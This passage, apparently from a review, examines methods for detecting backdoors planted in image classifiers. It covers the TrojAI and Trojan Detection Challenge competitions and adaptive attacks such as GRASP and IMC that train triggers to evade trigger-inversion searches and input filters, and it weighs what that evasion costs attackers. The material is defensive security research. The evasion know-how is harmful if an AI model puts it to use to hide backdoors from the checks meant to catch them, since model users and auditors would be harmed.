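A defender can allow for both effects by running the full set of searches on clean models and applying conformal calibration to the highest score from each model. With 99 representative clean models, this can limit false alarms to 5%. At the 40 hours per model estimated earlier for four templates and 1,000 labels, calibration would take about 165 days on one graphics processor. DeBackdoor's intended user has only the suspect model, so they cannot calibrate this way.

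A stricter threshold also misses more backdoors. Adding a template can therefore reduce coverage at a given false-alarm rate if it finds many natural triggers and few planted ones.

### What the public competitions tested

TrojAI, a US government programme, produced the largest set of test models described here. According to its final report, by Reese and colleagues, the organisers trained 19,264 models for their rounds and planted backdoors in about half. Each round had a public training set. The test models stayed on servers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran the entrants' programs without network access. Most rounds also had a third set to check whether entrants had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. The first image round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 in the third set.

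This arrangement hid the trigger in each test model, but entrants knew what kinds of trigger to expect. They could study backdoored examples in the training set, and Cheng and colleagues report that the organisers also described the triggers before each round. In later rounds, the organisers supplied fewer examples, sometimes one clean and one backdoored model, to encourage more general detectors.

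Reese and colleagues describe two kinds of image trigger, coloured or textured polygons and Instagram filters. Some polygons worked only on one class, in one part of the image or in one colour. They call the last kind "spectral-conditional", where "spectral" refers to colour, not spatial frequency. The filters did test detectors beyond small patches, but Reese and colleagues describe no triggers based on warps, rounding or frequency coefficients.

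ODSCAN, one of the most successful entries, shows how much this knowledge could help. It scans models that locate objects in pictures, and it searches only for polygon-shaped patches, which excludes changes to the whole image. The ODSCAN paper argues that attacks on real objects mostly need patches, because an attacker can stick a patch on a car but can't easily alter the entire scene. ODSCAN came first in one round with an AUROC of 0.926, which is good evidence that it can find polygons in unfamiliar models but not that it can find warps.

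False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, even though the organisers tried to make the test models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. In object detectors, an ordinary adversarial patch could reach an ASR above 50%, while the search for a planted trigger often recovered one with an ASR of only 50% to 70%. ODSCAN therefore also considered the model's confidence score for each object. Models from less careful developers may contain even more natural triggers than the TrojAI models did.

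The choice of measure also affected the competition. The organisers originally ranked entries by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities. The programme later switched to AUROC. In one image round, an entry ranked models better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71, but its probabilities were misleading. Its cross-entropy was 6.19, much worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model.

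The Trojan Detection Challenge at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had separate tasks for detecting backdoors, naming the target label and reconstructing the trigger. The triggers were patches and blends. Popovic and colleagues report that the highest-scoring of the 39 submissions trained a classifier on the weights of 1,000 clean and backdoored models from the competition's training set. They do not say what the organisers told entrants about the trigger types, but entrants could learn from the examples in the training set. DeBackdoor later beat all the submissions without using those examples, though it had templates for both patches and blends.

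Both competitions tested whether a detector could handle new models. Testing whether it can handle new transforms would require organisers to withhold entire families of trigger. They could let entrants develop detectors on patches and filters, fix the thresholds and computing budget, and test the detectors on warps, rounding and frequency coefficients. For frequency triggers, they could withhold the low, middle and high bands individually or in combination. Reporting each family's detection rate at the same false-alarm rate would prevent good results on patches from hiding failures on other families. Publishing the recovered triggers would help others identify detections that relied on by-products.

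BEAGLE's patch scanner has already failed a small test of this kind, missing every warp backdoor that Cheng and colleagues tried it on. TrojAI's experience with different kinds of data also suggests that such tests would be hard to pass. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked on images often failed on text and took significant work to adapt.

Success on a withheld family would show that a detector can handle triggers its developers had not prepared for, but the organisers would still have chosen that family from the attacks they could think of. They would also need new families for each round, because entrants could write templates for the old ones once the results were published.

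## Whether coverage survives an attacker who knows the defence

A competition that withholds a family of triggers tests detectors against attacks their developers did not expect, but those attacks aren't adapted to the detectors. A real attacker can read a detector's paper, download its code and keep training the backdoor until the detector's search no longer finds it. Researchers call an attack "adaptive" if it is designed with knowledge of the defence. If an attacker can hide a trigger that already lies inside the search space, adding more transforms to the search won't help.

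The usual standard for adaptive tests comes from research on adversarial examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests of their own. They conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated, because each attack needs careful tuning to the particular defence. Testing a new defence against strong existing attacks is useful but doesn't meet this standard.

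For backdoors, the standard means the test attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and its thresholds, but not the random choices the defender makes afterwards. The attack has to get past every part of the defence at once while keeping the backdoor working. Evaluators should also report results for the strongest attack they found, at the same false-alarm rate as before. A detector that catches 95% of the models from each of nineteen attacks and none from a twentieth averages about 90%, but an attacker who knows this will use the twentieth.

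Backdoor defenders have one advantage over people who defend against adversarial examples, which is that they can act after the attacker. A backdoor attacker has to commit to a trigger during training, and a buyer may scan the model a year later with a search that did not exist at the time. Someone who makes an adversarial example sees the finished model and its defence before acting.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present *TrojanZoo*, an open platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences against each other. They recommend testing a defence first against attacks that use a fixed trigger, then against attacks that partly optimise the trigger, then against attacks that optimise the trigger and model together, and finally against attacks adapted to the defence. They point out that TrojAI could not include the last step because its organisers had fixed the attacks in advance. Trigger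 inversion won nine of eleven TrojAI rounds by the count in *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), but the attackers in those rounds could not respond to it.

### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Papers often describe a defence as tested against "new" or "unseen" attacks, which can mean three different things.

| What is new to the defence | Example from the earlier sections | Result |
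|---|---|---|
| The trigger, but not its family | ODSCAN searching for unfamiliar polygons in TrojAI models | AUROC of 0.926 in one round |
| The family of trigger | BEAGLE's patch scanner on models with a warp backdoor | Found none of 20 |
| The way the model learned the trigger | Neural Cleanse on warps trained with and without WaNet's noise mode | Detected the backdoor only without noise mode |

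Only the last row describes a backdoor trained to defeat the search. The attacker used the same kind of warp in both cases and changed only the training, so a wider choice of templates would not explain the difference. A defence can do well on unfamiliar polygons but fail completely on warps, and even with exactly the right template for warps, it can miss a warp backdoor that an attacker trained to escape it.

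An attack with "adaptive" in its name is not necessarily adapted to the defence a paper is testing. Adaptive-Blend, for example, is adapted to defences that look for a gap between the activations of clean and triggered images, so it is just an ordinary attack when used to test a trigger search.

### The tests that defenders ran on their own methods

The K-Arm paper reports one of the clearest tests of an attacker who knows the defence. Training models to suppress the scores used in K-Arm's screening step sharply reduced both detection and clean accuracy. The attacker knew the weak point, the paper reports detection before and after the attack, and a customer who tested the model would probably notice the loss of accuracy.

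BEAGLE's developers tested it against three adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence. They report that BEAGLE worked as well as before in most cases, and that where it did worse, the attack was not effective. The main paper gives no figures and refers the reader to a supplement. What counts as "not effective" matters, because an attack success rate (ASR) of 60% would be disappointing to a researcher but might still be enough for a criminal.

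UNICORN's main experiments use eight existing attacks, none designed to evade it, so they don't show how well it works against an attacker who targets it. Two of the attacks, WaNet and BppAttack, include training steps that defeat a pixel search. UNICORN still does well on both, which shows that a learned transform can overcome evasion aimed at an older method.

An attacker who did so would know UNICORN's limits on mask size and visible change. These settings matter a good deal. For a patch backdoor, the similarity between the activations produced by the recovered and planted triggers was 0.88 with the default mask limit of 10%, 0.46 with a limit of 1%, and 0.80 with a limit of 20%. UNICORN uses values that suit the known attacks, but a new attacker need not use a trigger that suits those values.

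REFINE swaps the class labels using a random permutation that it keeps secret. With ten classes, 1,334,961 permutations leave no label in place, so an attacker can't prepare for a particular one. According to *REFINE*, the secrecy helps against attackers who know the method. It gives less protection against an attacker who only wants the model to predict any wrong label.

The best measurement for input filters comes from *Check Your Other Door!*, whose frequency attack survived compression after training on compressed images. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* also tested its own defence, a cosine-transform detector, which missed many of the paper's smooth triggers.

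DeBackdoor's results include attacks newer than some of its templates, but those attacks weren't necessarily designed to defeat it. DeBackdoor's search assumes that a nearly correct trigger partly works. An adaptive test would have to include a backdoor that a nearly correct trigger doesn't activate even partly.

### Why trigger inversion works

Zhu and colleagues examined that assumption by asking how far a trigger can be altered before the backdoor stops responding. They call this limit the trigger's effective radius. For one image, it is the smallest change within the trigger's area that makes the model stop predicting the target label. The model's radius is the average over many images.

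Suppose a trigger sets one pixel to 200, and the backdoor responds to any value between 150 and 250. The radius is 50, and a search that moves in steps of 20 is certain to land in that range. If the backdoor responds only to values between 198 and 202, the radius is 2, and the same search has about a one in five chance of landing in the range. Smaller steps would help, but the search would take longer and be more likely to settle on something else first. Outside the narrow range, the model's output may also not indicate which direction to search.

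Zhu and colleagues measured the radius for ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including patches, blends, sine-wave stripes, LIRA and WaNet, and compared it with how well Neural Cleanse detected each attack. They trained ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack. Attacks with a larger radius were easier to detect, and radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in detection (r² = 0.60). This correlation over ten attacks can't show that a larger radius makes an attack easier to detect, because the attacks also differ in size, visibility and training.

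Their explanation is that triggers are usually much simpler than the objects in a picture. A model learns a simple trigger so thoroughly that the backdoor often tolerates more noise than the model's ordinary classifications do. This helps the search, because any of the many variations that the backdoor responds to will do.

The UNICORN paper reports the same tolerance, which it calls inaccuracy, and finds that pixel-space attacks are more accurate than attacks in other spaces. This suggests that UNICORN's success on filters, warps and rounding depends partly on how loosely current attacks train those triggers. If so, attackers could tighten these triggers more than they could tighten patches.

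### What happens when the trigger is more precise

A backdoor doesn't need a large radius to work. Zhu and colleagues developed GRASP to narrow the radius of any trigger the attacker chooses. Unlike the precautions in WaNet and BppAttack, GRASP only requires adding data to the training set, so an attacker can use it just by contributing poisoned images to someone else's dataset.

They combined GRASP with seven attacks and ran four searches on the resulting models. TABOR adds further limits on the trigger to Neural Cleanse, and Pixel is a later search with an improved optimiser. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, where 0.5 is random guessing. The last two columns are averages over the seven attacks.

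| Search | BadNets patch | With GRASP | All seven attacks | With GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| TABOR | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| K-Arm | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Pixel | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The templates of all four searches cover the patch trigger in the first two columns, so missing coverage can't explain the drop. Neural Cleanse and TABOR scored close to chance. Pixel still detected many of the patch models, which suggests that a better optimiser recovers some of the lost detection performance. GRASP targets a weakness common to gradient searches, so an attack designed specifically against Pixel might lower its score further.

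The exact figures may be unreliable. The paper attributes this table to a single network architecture, for which it describes two clean and two backdoored models per dataset and attack. Four models can't produce an AUROC of 0.55, so the sample must have been larger or pooled in a way the paper does not explain. However, the drop appears for all seven attacks and on two other datasets.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the Neural Cleanse test on the patch with three optimisers and with steps down to a tenth of the smallest usual size. With the smallest steps, the AUROC was still about 0.55.

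The triggers the searches did recover were seldom the planted ones. Their masks overlapped the real masks by less than 20%, and many also worked fairly well on clean models, so they were probably natural triggers. GRASP also weakened repair. Retraining a model on the trigger that TABOR recovered lowered the ASR by 97.5 points for an ordinary BadNets patch, but by only 1.5 points after GRASP.

Searches that don't use gradients may have the same weakness. Hwang and Seok's search, which only queried the model, rarely found a working trigger in GRASP models. DeBackdoor's simulated annealing also follows gradual improvements in a score, so it could be vulnerable too, although neither study tested this.

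None of the seven attacks in the table uses a warp, a photo filter, rounding or overwritten frequency coefficients. The closest evidence comes from DFST, which changes the style of the whole picture. GRASP lowered the AUROC of ABS on DFST from 0.67 to 0.63, but with 20 models that difference is too small to mean much. The effect of a more precise trigger is therefore well supported for pixel triggers but still a prediction for other transforms.

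### Attacks adapted to one defence at a time

Pang and colleagues started from IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the model together. Even without adaptation to Neural Cleanse, IMC lowered the target label's average anomaly index to 1.66, below the detection threshold of 2. An ordinary BadNets patch scored 3.08. ABS still gave the same IMC models a suspicious index of 3.15.

They then adapted IMC to one defence from each of four groups: an autoencoder that reconstructs each input, retraining the model against adversarial examples, the input filter STRIP, and ABS. In each case the attacker knew how the defence worked and added a training objective to evade it. The adapted version did better than the original against all four. With a 6-by-6 patch, it raised the ASR remaining after the autoencoder by 80% and lowered the share of triggered inputs that STRIP caught by more than 85 percentage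 points.

STRIP's results also show how much a defence's apparent success depends on the attack used to test it. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 99% of the inputs with IMC's triggers and 7% of those with BadNets patches. A paper that tested only the unadapted IMC would have reported nearly perfect detection. Detection fell by more than 85 points when IMC was adapted, so STRIP can't have caught more than 15% of the adapted triggers.

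Pang and colleagues conclude that most existing defences are potentially evadable. The word "potentially" matters because they adapted the attack to only four of the fourteen defences on their platform. Still, those four work in very different ways, and there is no obvious reason to expect a defence that nobody has attacked this way to be an exception.

The attacker in these experiments controls the model's training and supplies the model to the victim, which fits a downloaded model better than a poisoned dataset. The platform predates UNICORN, FeatureRE, BAN, DeBackdoor and REFINE, and Zhu and colleagues did not test those methods either. The independent evidence therefore concerns older defences, most of which are not claimed to cover every transform.

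### What evasion costs the attacker

Defenders often reply that a trigger which escapes the search may work less often, be easier to see or reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs. If these drawbacks are large enough, the defence is useful even when it detects nothing. Some papers measured the drawbacks, while others only argue that they exist.

| Defence | Effect of the evasion | Price to the attacker |
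|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | Detection fell from 100% to 70%, then 40% | Measured: clean accuracy fell from 80% to 71%, then 66% |
| JPEG compression | ASR after compression rose from almost zero to over 80% | Measured: small with 1% of the data poisoned, but ruinous with 0.2% |
| Four trigger searches, in tests by Zhu and colleagues | Mean AUROC fell by 0.12 to 0.16 | Measured: little or no loss of ASR on corrupted images |
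| STRIP, in tests by Pang and colleagues | Detection fell by over 85 points | Measured in part: larger patches evade better |
| BEAGLE | Worse in a minority of cases | Asserted in the main paper, without figures |
| DeBackdoor, for warps outside its grid range | Not tested | Asserted: such warps are visible or ineffective |

GRASP is the hardest case for the defenders' reply because its trigger, though more precise than an ordinary BadNets trigger, survived most image changes about as well. Zhu and colleagues compared a BadNets model with a GRASP model on images altered in ways the attacker had not planned for, at five levels of severity. Averaged over the five levels, ASR was 84.2% for BadNets and 82.2% for GRASP when the brightness changed, 55.1% and 57.4% under JPEG compression, and 31.6% and 39.9% when the contrast changed. They report similar results for most of the fifteen kinds of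 damage they tried.

The experiments compared only two models, so differences of two points mean little. They also altered whole images that contained an exact digital trigger. An attacker who sends image files can reproduce a trigger exactly every time, so the need for precision may not hinder them. The experiments did not test physical triggers, such as a note stuck on a road sign, where the attacker can't control the angle, the distance from the camera or the light.

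Making a trigger less visible can greatly weaken a simple attack while leaving a more sophisticated one effective. Pang and colleagues made triggers 80% transparent and measured the attack success rate (ASR) with no defence in place, allowing a loss of clean accuracy of at most 3%. With a 7-by-7 patch on a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs, BadNets reached an ASR of only 11.4%, about chance level, while IMC reached 96.6%. A defender who measures this effect with BadNets would therefore greatly overestimate how much success a better-prepared attacker loses by making the trigger harder to see.

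Even the larger patches that helped IMC evade the four defences are fairly small. A 6-by-6 patch covers 3.5% of a 32-by-32 image. In an automated system, perhaps nobody sees the patch even during the attack, so how much an attacker cares about being noticed varies by application.

Popovic and colleagues base DeBackdoor on the stronger argument that a backdoor is of little use unless its trigger nearly always works. This is reasonable if the attacker has only one attempt. But if a trigger works 70% of the time and attempts are independent, three attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. An attacker can therefore accept a less reliable trigger against a face-recognition system that allows repeated attempts than against a car passing a stop sign.

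An attacker can make a trigger too precise. If a backdoor tolerates less noise than the model's ordinary classifications do, an operator can add moderate noise to every input and stop the trigger without changing the other predictions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise keeping the backdoor's radius above that of the main task, although another passage in their paper states the relation the other way round. They found this easy to achieve, because an ordinary patch backdoor starts with a radius far larger than it needs. In a test against RAB, a defence that trains on noisy data, the attack success rate of DFST on CIFAR-10 was 95.3% without GRASP and 94.6% with it.

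In the other comparisons, GRASP did not make attacks noticeably easier to stop with six further repair methods, but the researchers had paired each method with an attack already known to evade it. They don't show that an ordinary patch with GRASP would survive those methods. A patch precise enough to escape a trigger search might still fail against pruning or an input filter, so combined defences may work better than the paper's conclusion suggests.

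Pang and colleagues recommend combining defences for this reason. Noise and trigger inversion are a natural pair because inversion more easily finds backdoors that tolerate changes to the trigger, while noise more easily disables those that need a precise trigger. To evade both, an attacker needs a backdoor tolerant enough to survive the noise but precise enough to escape the search. The range of such backdoors appears to be wide for patches, but these studies do not measure it for warps, filters, rounding or frequency triggers.
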